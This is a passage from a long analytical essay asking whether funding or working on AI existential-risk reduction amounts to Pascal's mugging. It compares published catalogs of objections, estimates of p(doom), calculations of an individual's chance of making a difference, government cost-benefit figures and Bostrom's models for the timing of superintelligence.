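- multiply a tiny probability by a huge value themselves, which is the reasoning that critics of fanaticism reject.

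A high p(doom) does not answer the Pascal's mugging objection, because a person can face a likely catastrophe and still have almost no chance of preventing it. It also does not answer Thorstad, who assumes a high risk from the start.

A catalog can't fairly be faulted for omitting an objection that nobody had made yet. Yudkowsky described Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Matthews raised the same kind of objection against AI safety in Vox in 2015. Greaves and MacAskill discussed ambiguity aversion in 2021, and Thorstad's argument dates from 2022. All these objections also concern what people should do about the risk, so a catalog meant only to show that the risk is real can reasonably leave them out.

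### Multiplying by infinity

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorted 35 objections to AI risk into six groups in May 2021. He knew of no earlier taxonomy. None of the 35 is Pascal's mugging, fanaticism or ambiguity aversion. Thorstad's argument came too late for him to include, but the mugging objection was already 14 years old.

The omission matters more because Yampolskiy argues not only that the risk is real but also that AI safety should get higher priority and more money. He also writes that denial of AI risk is often implicit, as when people accept the science but don't act on it. By that standard, someone who puts the risk at 20%, finds Thorstad convincing and gives to a malaria charity might count as being in denial about AI, even though they disagree with Yampolskiy about priorities and not about whether the risk is real.

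Yampolskiy's closest entry is "Something Else is More Important", the view that climate change, pandemics or social injustice should come first. He replies that safe superintelligence might solve every other existential threat, so money spent on it would indirectly help with those problems too. The main reply to Thorstad, about a year later, was similar. Yampolskiy calls safe superintelligence only a possible solution, and he doesn't discuss how it would stay safe or prevent people from building a dangerous rival. Bernard later needed five premises to cover those steps.

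Yampolskiy comes closest to discussing the chance of making a difference when he answers people who think nobody can solve the problem of controlling AI, which would make research on control wasted effort. He replies that the question is still open and that not trying is the first step towards failure. But he cites three papers for the view that parts of the problem are impossible, and he wrote two of them himself. Evidence that people can't control AI raises p(doom), but it also makes research on control less likely to succeed, which may weaken the case for funding it.

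Yampolskiy does use tiny probabilities in his reply to the objection "Superintelligence is Impossible". Most people who hold this view give superintelligence a very small but usually nonzero probability. He responds that "if even a tiniest probability is multiplied by the infinite value of the Universe", the result seems to count against their view. This argument has the same form and the same faults as Pascal's wager, with the universe in place of heaven.

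Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is infinity. If a safety project has infinite expected value because it might save the universe, so does a bednet that might save the life of a child who grows up to do the same, and the calculation can't rank the two. One objection Yampolskiy leaves for future work is that the risks of AI are minuscule compared with benefits such as immortality. Opponents who give AI even a tiny chance of producing infinite value could use his multiplication to argue for building it faster.

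He also multiplies the wrong probability. The sceptic's estimate that superintelligence is possible doesn't measure whether a particular project would make it safer. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a sceptic sees a one-in-a-million chance that anyone will ever build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that it would then kill everyone. The baseline risk is one in five million. If a research programme would remove a ten-thousandth of that risk, its chance of preventing extinction is 2 × 10<sup>−11</sup>. That is worth 0.16 expected lives if the sceptic counts the eight billion people now alive, or 200,000 if they count Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. So a sceptic who assigns the future a finite value may still have a reason to fund the programme. But that reason depends on a tiny probability of saving an enormous future, and a critic of fanaticism would reject it.

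The multiplication takes up one sentence of a long paper, and Yampolskiy's other replies don't depend on it. It appears again in Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy's much longer survey of March 2023, which sorts objections by the kind of mistake they see in each. They write that the mathematics seems to count against scepticism if someone multiplies even the tiniest probability by infinity.

This time they added a footnote calling Pascal's wager an arguable point, "however weak it may be". In a second footnote, attached to the next paragraph, they call it a logical point but not a convincing one. It isn't clear what they find weak. They may mean that the wager is a weak argument for worrying about AI, in which case they have no reason to multiply by infinity. Or they may mean that comparing their argument to the wager is a weak criticism, but they don't explain what is wrong with it.

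They could have drawn on one of their own sources, an interview with the science writer Tom Chivers. Its title describes AI as a plausible existential risk but adds that Chivers feels as if he is in Pascal's mugging. They cite the interview only to support the point that the stakes could hardly be higher.

They also cite a 2018 essay by Magnus Vinding throughout the survey. Vinding disputes the conclusion they need, arguing that altruists should perhaps not give AI priority. They note in a footnote that he doesn't object to worrying about small risks of terrible outcomes, and that he asks for a clear view of the probabilities to assess the expected value of working on them. His request is reasonable, and it concerns the value of the work as well as the size of the danger. In the sentence with the footnote, they say only that it is best to prepare for uncertain outcomes.

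### Caution without probabilities

Both surveys do better on uncertain probabilities, though neither mentions ambiguity aversion. In his conclusion, Yampolskiy appeals to the precautionary principle, which he takes from a paper that is sceptical of it. Under this principle, when an activity threatens serious or irreversible harm, people should take measures that prevent the possibility of harm, even if nobody has proved the causal link and the harm is unlikely. He also puts the burden on developers to prove that their systems are safe.

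This is a decision rule, so it meets the objection more directly than another estimate of p(doom) would. It resembles applying maxmin to the total outcome, which also gives the most weight to the worst plausible case. Its weakness is the phrase about measures that prevent the possibility of harm, which assumes that such measures exist and work. Someone who doubts that a safety project would help if AI turned out to be dangerous can accept the principle and still not fund the project.

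Narayanan and Kapoor would put the burden of proof on a government that restricts the technology, while Yampolskiy puts it on the company that builds it. When nobody has good evidence, their rules lead to opposite policies, and a reader has to decide whether it would be worse to restrict a safe technology or to allow a dangerous one. The precautionary principle is a more persuasive reason to make a company test its product than for a donor to choose AI safety over bednets, because the donor isn't threatening anyone with harm and both charities are trying to prevent it.

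Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy devote a section of their survey to the mistake of not worrying about something because it is uncertain. Elsewhere they discuss the AI researcher Andrew Ng's view that the future is too uncertain for anyone to think usefully about distant dangers. They reply that people can sometimes prepare for things that are hard to predict. That is true of many disasters, but people who disagree about how advanced AI will work may also disagree about what counts as preparation.

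The survey's comparison with asteroids is better. Governments take asteroid collisions seriously although they are rare, which answers the objection that a low probability is enough to make spending on a disaster unreasonable. The comparison is an incomplete defence of AI safety because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, nobody can estimate the risk from AI the way astronomers estimate the risk from asteroids.

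When the two writers respond to people who think it is impossible to prove that an AI system is aligned, they ask what other option would be more beneficial than putting our best efforts into the problem. There may be no other option if the question is how humanity can survive superintelligence. But a donor with $1,000 to give has many other options, and the survey doesn't compare AI safety with any of them in terms of lives saved.

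### Lists of reasons why it won't happen

PauseAI's *Rebutting Skeptical Arguments About AI Existential Risks* condenses the 2023 survey to one page. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. The page answers six objections:

- there is plenty of time;
- AI can't have human abilities;
- AI can't have goals of its own;
- people will keep control of it;
- it will share human values;
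- regulation will make it safe.

These are all reasons to think a catastrophe won't happen. The summary omits the multiplication by infinity and the footnotes on Pascal's wager. This is probably better for readers, but it also removes the only sign that anyone had raised the problem.

PauseAI concludes that caution makes sense "given the stakes involved", and that it seems unwise to dismiss the risk outright while the future remains unclear. A critic of fanaticism could accept this modest conclusion, because taking a risk seriously doesn't require giving it priority over everything else. The page refers readers with other objections to AISafety.info, which has an entry on Pascal's mugging.

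*Taxonomy of AI risk counterarguments*, a LessWrong post that cites a 2023 survey, lists positions that would imply that nobody should worry about existential risk from superintelligence, without trying to refute them. It sorts them into five groups: superintelligence won't arrive, it won't be able to take over, it won't want to, it will pose dangers that people solve in time, or its takeover would be a good thing.

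This scheme leaves out people who think that a takeover is possible and would be terrible, but that the argument for acting on it is bad. The omission is surprising because people on the forum had discussed Pascal's mugging for years. The author does say that the list is not comprehensive and mostly collects specific points of departure from the usual case for worrying about AI. That case is largely about what will happen, so the objections are too.

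Two of the positions are close to Thorstad's argument. One is held by the "apocalyptists", who expect war, disease or environmental collapse to end civilisation before superintelligence arrives. Thorstad thinks that even if humanity survives this century, something else may destroy it later. In both views, other disasters reduce the value of preventing one caused by AI, but the apocalyptists conclude that AI will never become a threat, while Thorstad grants that it is one.

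The view is apparently common. The post cites a British poll of people who put the risk from AI below 1%, in which 61% gave the reason that civilisation would be destroyed before then. Only 35% said that AI wouldn't want to defeat humanity, and 34% that it wouldn't be able to. Since the view isn't confined to philosophers, a catalog could discuss how other dangers affect the value of AI safety.

The other position belongs to the "Anthropociders", who think it would be good for AI to replace humanity, or for human life to end because it contains so much suffering. Thorstad also disputes the value of survival, but for a different reason. He thinks that future lives are good but that there will probably be fewer of them than his opponents suppose.

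The uncertainty objection appears in the comments. One reader, who couldn't find their own view on the list, argued that nobody can confidently estimate the odds of complete destruction because too many unforeseeable events lie ahead. This reader expected serious calamities but didn't think a pause made sense yet. Another reader replied that there is a lot of pressure to make AI systems act more independently, which is a reason to expect more danger. That reply doesn't help someone decide how to act when the odds are unknown.

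A third reader calculated that if about 50 counterarguments each have a 1% chance of being right, there is about a 39.5% chance that at least one is right. The calculation assumes the counterarguments are independent. Even if it is correct, there is still about a 60.5% chance that none of them is right. The mugging charge isn't one of these counterarguments.

### The direct answer

The AISafety.info entry, *Aren't AI existential risk concerns just an example of Pascal's mugging?*, is the only treatment here devoted to that charge. The undated entry explains well how the reward a mugger promises can grow faster than the promise's credibility falls. It then describes the critics' view that AI risk is similar, because the danger is speculative but might destroy eight billion lives and everything people could one day build across many galaxies.

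AISafety.info replies that this misdescribes the case for reducing the risk. People who make the case generally say that disaster is "actually quite plausible, and maybe even probable", rather than asking anyone to ignore how unlikely it is. We would be extremely surprised if the mugger turned out to be telling the truth, but we should be less surprised to be wiped out by a technology that is more intelligent than us and that we don't know how to control.

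This seems a fair description of how most people argue. Carlsmith, for example, uses six premises to argue that the catastrophe is reasonably likely. But the word "generally" is needed, because Yampolskiy, in his reply to people who think superintelligence is impossible, relies on the size of the loss to make up for a tiny probability. The people who talked to Matthews in 2015 did the same.

A footnote adds an argument about what should happen if a critic has some good reason, X, to think that an AI catastrophe is extremely improbable. A Pascalian argument might then be the only way left to justify concern. But if defenders don't rely on one, talk of muggings is unproductive, and the two sides should discuss X.

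This is good advice for critics who say "Pascal's mugging" when they believe that AI will never be more intelligent than people. They leave out the interesting part, which is why they believe it. Yudkowsky made much the same complaint in 2009 about people who dismissed any argument with large stakes.

The footnote doesn't address a critic who has no reason X but accepts that disaster is plausible and doubts that a particular donation or career has more than a minute chance of preventing it. The entry answers a different doubt, though AISafety.info could extend its own advice to this one. The critic presumably has some reason, call it Y, to think that the work won't help. Perhaps the field has too few good projects, or the companies will ignore its findings. The two sides should then discuss Y.

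The short entry's question can be read both ways because it uses the word "concerns". If a newcomer is concerned only that AI might kill everyone, the reply is enough. But the entry describes the charge as a claim about taking actions to reduce the risk, and its answer leaves out what any action would achieve.

*So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, an online answer accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says a rush to build smarter-than-human AI would most likely kill everyone, and treats the alternatives as niche scenarios. It also explains that the book's title doesn't express complete certainty, just as someone who sees a friend about to drink poison will shout "You'll die!" even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save the friend.

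The answer is about whether AI might leave some people alive, so readers shouldn't expect it to cover decision theory. If the estimate is right, the danger is nothing like the mugger's story. Ambiguity about the baseline risk would also matter less, because even the lowest credible estimate might be high.

The poison example is convincing partly because the shout has a good chance of working. The friend can hear the warning and only has to put the vial down. For AI, the remedy proposed in the answer is intervention by the international community. Governments acting together might well be able to stop the companies, and a treaty that worked would make an enormous difference. Someone who reads the book and writes to a politician has a much smaller chance of bringing the treaty about. Writing may still be worthwhile, but the reader needs an estimate of that chance, which a very high p(doom)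 doesn't provide.

### An academic comparison

Academic reviewers have more space than FAQ writers. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct three objections from newspapers, blogs and interviews, set out the premises of each and test them. They chose objections they considered most popular and wanted ones that had received little academic attention. Pascal's mugging would fit poorly in such a paper because it already has a large academic literature.

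Swoboda and colleagues complain that scholars have published hardly any rigorous opposition to the idea of existential risk from AI. That claim was too strong by January 2025, because Thorstad had already published his arguments about high risk, population and the singularity. The only work of his that they cite is a blog post on whether talk of existential risk distracts people from the harm AI does now.

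That distraction argument, the first of their three, is about priorities, and they find little evidence for it. California's governor signed laws on deepfakes but vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk, and interest in AI ethics has held steady or grown. They add that attention and resources are not always zero-sum, so concern about extinction can increase concern about other harms. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy likewise see a false appearance of scarcity in debates about what should come first.

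This may be right about public attention, and it is a fair reply to the newspapers, but it doesn't apply to a donor's budget. A donor who gives $1,000 to AI safety can't give the same $1,000 to a malaria charity, and Bostrom's case for putting existential risk first started from the premise that altruism is scarce.

Another objection is that the real danger is human recklessness, bias and greed, which people have reason to reduce anyway, so research on AI takeover needs few resources of its own. Swoboda and colleagues answer that people may need to study takeover to know which human failings matter most. They also point out that leading experts such as Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree so widely about the risk that some of them must be fundamentally wrong. They suggest that more drastic steps may be necessary given how little anyone knows.

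This treats uncertainty as a reason for more caution, as Yampolskiy's precautionary principle does. An ambiguity-averse donor could conclude the opposite and prefer a charity whose effects are known. Greaves and MacAskill had explained that the conclusions differ because the first comes from caution about how the world turns out, and the second from caution about what the donor's own gift achieves. The review doesn't draw that distinction.

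The third objection is that people will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI, the simplest being not to build it. Here the review discusses the chance that humanity as a whole could make a difference. It finds early intervention the most promising, but says it is doubtful that people would recognise the danger in time or cooperate. It cites the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023, which no leading lab joined.

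The example shows why the catastrophe might happen, and it is also evidence that one well-known way of preventing it had failed. Swoboda and colleagues use it only to defend the claim that the risk is real, much as Yampolskiy uses his results on controlling AI. The review doesn't address which other efforts are more likely to succeed, which a reader deciding where to give money would need to know.

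Some of the gaps in the catalogs may come from how people end up writing them. In 2019 Trammell, the economist who later defended the case for the long term against Thorstad, described a filter. If people study the deeper arguments for a view only after finding the first ones convincing, nearly everyone who knows the whole case will believe it, and each doubter's reason will look wrong to almost everyone who knows the usual reply. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote Trammell to explain why weak objections to AI risk keep appearing in public. The filter applies equally to people who compile lists of objections, since those who left the debate because they rejected the step from risk to priority are unlikely to compile one.

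### The treatments compared

In the table, "outside its question" means that a source covers a narrower topic, so the omission isn't a fault. The chance of making a difference has its own column because a source can discuss it without mentioning Pascal's mugging.

| Source | Main conclusion | Pascal's mugging or fanaticism | Chance of making a difference | Uncertain probabilities | High risk makes survival worth less |
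|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, 2021 | AI safety needs higher priority | No entry; multiplies a tiny probability by infinite value | Briefly, for the field as a whole | Decision rule: precaution | Not yet published |
| Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023 | AI safety needs more resources | Repeats the multiplication; two footnotes on Pascal's wager | Briefly, for the field as a whole | Decision rule: prepare anyway | Absent |
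| PauseAI, 2023 or later | Caution makes sense | Absent; links to AISafety.info | Absent | Decision rule: caution, in a sentence | Absent |
| *Taxonomy of AI risk counterarguments*, 2023 or later | None; sorts reasons not to worry | Absent | Absent | Only in a comment | Absent; lists two related views |
| AISafety.info's entry, undated | Reducing AI risk is not a mugging | "The probability is not small" | Absent | "The probability is not small" | Outside its question |
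| Swoboda and colleagues, 2025 | Three popular objections fail | Outside its question | For humanity as a whole | Disagreement supports caution | Outside its question |
| If Anyone Builds It, one online answer, 2025 | Governments must intervene | "The probability is not small" | Assumes that intervention would work | Admits uncertainty; "the probability is not small" | Outside its question |

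## Fuller answers: the chance of making a difference and the people alive now, 2022 to 2026

Most catalogs discuss whether a catastrophe is likely but not whether the reader could do anything to prevent it. In April 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley wrote a short forum post about that gap. He thinks people who call AI safety a case of Pascal's mugging are wrong, and so are those who reply that it can't be one because p(doom) is high.

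### The coin at the end of time

Thornley asks us to imagine that God will toss a coin at the end of time. On heads, everyone goes to heaven, and on tails, everyone goes to hell. A stranger in a dark alley says he will make the coin land heads if you give him your wallet. You think there is a one-in-a-bajillion chance he is telling the truth, and he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. When you say this sounds like Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be, because the chance of everyone going to hell is 50%.

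Nobody would hand over a wallet because of that answer. The stranger makes a difference only if he has the power he claims and the coin would otherwise have landed tails, so the chance that he makes a difference is half of one in a bajillion. If hell were certain without him, the chance would be one in a bajillion, which is still tiny.

The reply that p(doom) is high, which AISafety.info also gives, therefore needs the further premise that if the risk is high, you have a good chance of averting it. Thornley thinks this premise is much too doubtful to leave unstated when someone is deciding whether to work on AI safety.

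One commenter pointed out that people who give this reply often have a different question in mind, about what governments or society should do. In that debate, both sides usually assume that strong measures would reduce the risk, and the critic doubts only that the danger is real enough to justify them. Thornley agreed that the missing premise is safe to assume when the actor is the US government or the whole world. So a reply that works for a voter can still be a bad answer for a graduate choosing a career.

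He also thinks that the graduate's chance is high enough. He writes that the outcome is still open and that his readers are at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so they can influence those in charge through a few other people. Another commenter added that policy makers are fairly easy to reach.

That shows influence is possible, but not how strong it is. Suppose there are four links, each with a one-in-ten chance of passing your view on, and that persuading the person at the end has a one-in-100 chance of preventing the catastrophe. Your chance of preventing it is then one in a million. If each link has only a one-in-100 chance, yours is one in ten billion. Thornley gives no figures. People who want to build AI faster also have connections they can use.

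Another commenter objected that the stranger in the alley either keeps his promise or does nothing, while AI safety projects can also backfire. Thornley accepted that people going into the field should take this into account.

The correction could be large. If a project has a three-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a two-in-a-million chance of causing one, its net chance of preventing one is one in a million. If its chance of causing one is instead four in a million, the project does harm in expectation, and the expected harm grows with the stakes.

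### Red hair and free ice cream

Ozy Brennan's *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* defends the reply that Thornley criticises. For a magazine article, Brennan asked people who work in AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. Their answers were numbers like 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. Nobody said the chance was one in a sextillion but still worth worrying about because of the number of future lives. Brennan's own guess is about 1%, roughly the chance that someone has red hair, and we reason about chances like that all the time.

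Brennan compares a 10% risk to a library that gives out free ice cream one day a week, when you have forgotten which day. Nobody would accuse you of Pascalian reasoning for going to check. But the comparison has the same flaw as Yudkowsky's cryonics example, because your chance of making a difference by going is the same as the chance that it is ice cream day, one in seven. In AI safety, your chance of making a difference can be far smaller than the risk. A commenter who works in the field said the best version of the Pascal's mugging charge is that a typical person's influence on the risk is vanishingly small, even if the risk itself is not.

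The post is stronger as an argument about regulation, and Brennan uses it to argue that governments should ban the deployment of advanced AI that nobody has verified as aligned. A law could change the risk a great deal, so it makes sense to start with the size of the risk.

Brennan also describes the optimizer's curse. If you choose the project with the highest estimated benefit, you will tend to choose one whose estimate is too high, and the problem gets worse as estimates become more speculative. Brennan uses this against people who reason about one-in-a-sextillion chances, but anyone who compares 50 AI safety projects and picks the most impressive has the same problem.

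### Pilots and asteroids

A small chance may still be worth acting on. In 2022 Gregory Lewis, who works on existential risk, argued that people routinely act on chances of around one in a million and that we think they are right to do so.

His main example is aviation. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, and engine failures cause fatal crashes on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise for engine failures in simulators and decide before each flight what they will do if an engine stops during take-off. A pilot who skipped all this would probably come to no harm, but we admire the careful ones and don't accuse them of falling for Pascal's mugging. Structural engineers and building inspectors also spend their careers slightly reducing the chance of rare disasters.

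Lewis concludes that nobody should dismiss a chance of one in a million or more as Pascalian. He does not set an exact boundary, though 10<sup>−10</sup> seems to him a reasonable candidate for a Pascalian probability.

He also notes that the answer depends on how we divide up the risk. By his rough estimate, crossing a road without looking causes a serious injury about eight times in a million. Someone who ignored that risk at every crossing could run a considerable risk over a lifetime. He therefore suggests taking a chance seriously if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing up the risk.

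The comparison with aviation makes AI safety work look a little more certain to help than it is. There are millions of flights a year, so pilot training is almost certain to prevent some crashes, whereas AI safety researchers might all spend their careers on a catastrophe that was never going to happen or that they couldn't stop. Lewis's asteroid example is a closer match. He puts the chance of a collision with a "planet killer" at between one in a million and one in ten million per century, so the astronomers who watch for one will almost certainly retire without finding it, but most of us are still glad that they look.

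Astronomers, however, have good evidence for their figure. One commenter suggested that the quality of the evidence matters more than the size of the probability. A one-in-a-trillion chance may be worth acting on if it comes from a sound model of asteroid impacts, while a probability that somebody has more or less made up could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Lewis replied that he would rather lower a poorly supported estimate, perhaps by a lot, and then treat the result like any other probability. His approach resembles Karnofsky's adjustment for charities, and it works only if people can say roughly how far to lower the estimate.

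### From 10% to one in a million

Thornley, Brennan and Lewis don't calculate one person's chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. A simple version of that calculation, with invented figures, starts with a baseline risk of 10% and 10,000 people whose work together cuts it to 9%.

- The whole field's chance of preventing the catastrophe: 10% × 1/10 = 1%
- The average person's chance: 1% ÷ 10,000 = one in a million
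- Expected lives saved per person, out of eight billion: 8,000

If the baseline risk is 0.4%, the field's chance of making a difference is 0.04%. The average person in the field then has a four in 100 million chance, which equals 320 expected lives saved.

For comparison, Greaves and MacAskill's figure for bednets works out at $4,000 per life saved, so someone who gave $20,000 a year for 40 years would save about 200 people. On these figures, the career in AI safety does more good at either level of risk, even if future generations count for nothing. At 0.4%, though, the advantage is so small that a modest change in another input would reverse it.

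The world's population is the only well-established input to the chain. The baseline risk is a judgment. The cut of a tenth is the weakest figure, because nobody has a record of AI catastrophes that safety research prevented. If the true cut is a hundredth, the results fall to 800 and 32 lives. The number of people working on AI safety is also a guess, and it isn't clear who should count, since officials and executives who wouldn't describe their job as AI safety may make some of the most important decisions.

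The average can also mislead someone thinking of joining the field. If the field's effect grows with the square root of its size, the next person adds only half the average. A particular person might be many times more or less useful than that, or might do harm.

An individual's chance of one in a million just passes Lewis's test. A chance of four in 100 million fails it, although the whole field's chance, one in 2,500, passes. A threshold of one in 100,000 excludes each individual in both cases but not the field, so it again leaves a worthwhile project with nobody to carry it out.

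### What forecasters say about extinction

Each percentage point of baseline risk adds 800 lives to the average person's result, so it matters whether the risk is nearer 10% or 0.4%. Estimates differ a lot between groups, and so do the events they describe.

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 people gave a probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The survey ran again in 2024, but in October 2025 AI Impacts' *FAQ* described the results as "coming soon".

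Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate short-term forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters put the chance of extinction from all causes by 2100 at 1%, while experts put it at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the median estimates were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts.

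In its newest survey, from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a less extreme event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if AI can by then match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Extinction would have to be less likely than this in either case, since most events that kill a tenth of humanity would leave survivors.

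| Who answered | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment by AI, no date | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by AI before 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by AI before 2100 | 3% |
| Experts, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% |
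| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The last row comes from the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which 59 people answered before a meeting on existential risk in February 2026. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The organisers warn that people who choose this work have usually already concluded that the risk is serious. The question also covered outcomes other than death. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.

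Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in autumn 2026 that he thinks the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is above 10%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes him and suggests that people who give such numbers are making them up.

Track records don't show whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had done about equally well on the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. The institute also brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group started at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%, and neither moved far after discussion. If those were risks of extinction, the average person's contribution in the chain would be worth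 16,000 lives on the first figure and 96 on the second.

### Leaving out future generations

The chain counts only people already alive, so nobody can make up for a tiny probability by naming a bigger payoff. With eight billion lives at stake, a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of preventing extinction is worth less than a billionth of a life.

Much of Thorstad's challenge also disappears. In his Simple Model, cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth *fv* at any level of risk. If only the lives of people alive now count, the cut is worth

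*f* × *r* × 8 billion lives

where *r* is the risk, so doubling the risk doubles the value. His argument still applies to the extent that some other disaster might kill the same people later. But even at a constant risk of 20% per century, someone who would otherwise live another 40 years loses less than two of them on average.

The chance of making a difference matters more in the argument from present lives, because there are no longer 10<sup>16</sup> future lives to compensate for a low chance. The argument does not show that this chance is any higher.

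### What a government should pay

A government has a better chance of making a difference than a single researcher. Shulman and Thornley calculate what the US government should spend to prevent catastrophes that would kill at least five billion people. They use Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three risks are independent, the total is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. The average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in one of these catastrophes in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

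They propose a package that includes AI safety research, vaccines, protective equipment, a network to detect new diseases in wastewater, and nuclear arms control. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. American agencies already put a money value on small reductions in the risk of death, based on what people will pay for them, so the calculation takes three steps:

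1. A cut of 0.1 percentage points saves at least 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, that is worth $1.27 trillion.
3. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The package therefore passes even without counting benefits to foreigners. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, and a cut of that size would make the benefits more than five times the costs. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the ratio rises above 20.

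The mugging charge is about the figure of 0.1 percentage points, for which the chapter offers little evidence. The chapter claims that, across a huge set of possible worlds that fit what we know in 2025, the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000. It calls this a low bar, and the bar does seem low, but it says there isn't space to defend the claim fully.

Most of the money would also go on preventing disease. Of the about $320 billion in the chapter's cost breakdown, nearly $300 billion is for pandemic measures and up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. On the same cautious assumptions, the AI spending would pay for itself if it had a one-in-65,000 chance of preventing a global catastrophe within the decade. Many people who doubt that one researcher can do much would still think a $10 billion programme had a better chance than that, provided they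 expected it to do more good than harm.

The pandemic measures have a second justification. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad happen about once a century. Shulman and Thornley can therefore defend the spending using records of past pandemics, without forecasting anything unprecedented. AI spending has no such justification, so a government that dislikes uncertain probabilities could fund the pandemic measures and still hesitate over AI.

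Ord disagreed with their claim that the argument from future generations demands too much of people alive now. He replied that, according to many moral views, it is especially bad for one generation to end humanity, and that the reasons can concern the past as well as the future. If he is right, governments can give weight to future people without letting the interests of 10<sup>16</sup> of them override everything else.

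### When existing people should accept the risk

Counting only existing people can also favour building superintelligence sooner. Bostrom (2026) makes this case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, although his earlier calculation with 10<sup>16</sup> future lives is a main source of the suspicion that AI safety is a Pascal's mugging. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette, a comparison he objects to, because everyone now alive will otherwise die within decades.

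Suppose that people have 40 years left on average. A successful superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everybody's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33%.

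That model compares launching now with never launching. In the next model, safety research lowers the risk each year, but people keep dying during the delay. The table gives the best delay for some of the combinations in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
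| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

In the third row, the best policy is to launch when the risk falls to about 19%. The model assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, and those who die before the launch lose the chance to live for centuries. Once the risk is below 19%, another year of research saves fewer people than die during that year.

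Assuming a yearly death risk of one in 40 overstates the harm of waiting. Bostrom says that 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. He gets the higher rate by giving everyone the same yearly risk of death, although most people alive today are young enough to wait a while. At a death rate of 0.8%, the same reasoning supports launching once the risk has fallen to about 6%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay is then about ten years instead of eight months.

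Other changes favour waiting. With a discount rate of 3% a year, an initial risk of 50% and no safety progress, the best choice is never to launch. If the risk falls by 1% a year, the best delay is 29 years. But Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study a system that is ready to deploy, so in many of his scenarios the best plan is to develop AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it fully.

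In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström says he thinks Bostrom supports accelerating AI, which he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances. Other readers objected that the models leave out futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI, and that people want their children to be happy and the world to continue. Bostrom answered that he does not consider a 97% risk acceptable and that, all things considered, he would not endorse the view that only existing people matter. He had left the effects on future generations for later work.

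Safety research that causes no delay is very valuable on his assumptions. Preventing a catastrophe at launch gives each person 1,400 years instead of the 40 left in an ordinary lifetime, so the researcher with a one-in-a-million chance of preventing one does 35 times as much good, in years of life, as in the chain above. A long pause is harder to justify. If the Earth stays habitable for a billion years, a ten-year delay takes up a hundred-millionth of that time, and someone who counts future generations should accept it for any cut in extinction risk larger than that. A campaigner who stops counting those generations, to avoid the mugging charge and Thorstad's argument, loses that reason for waiting and has to show that a pause is justified despite the loss to people who will die during it.
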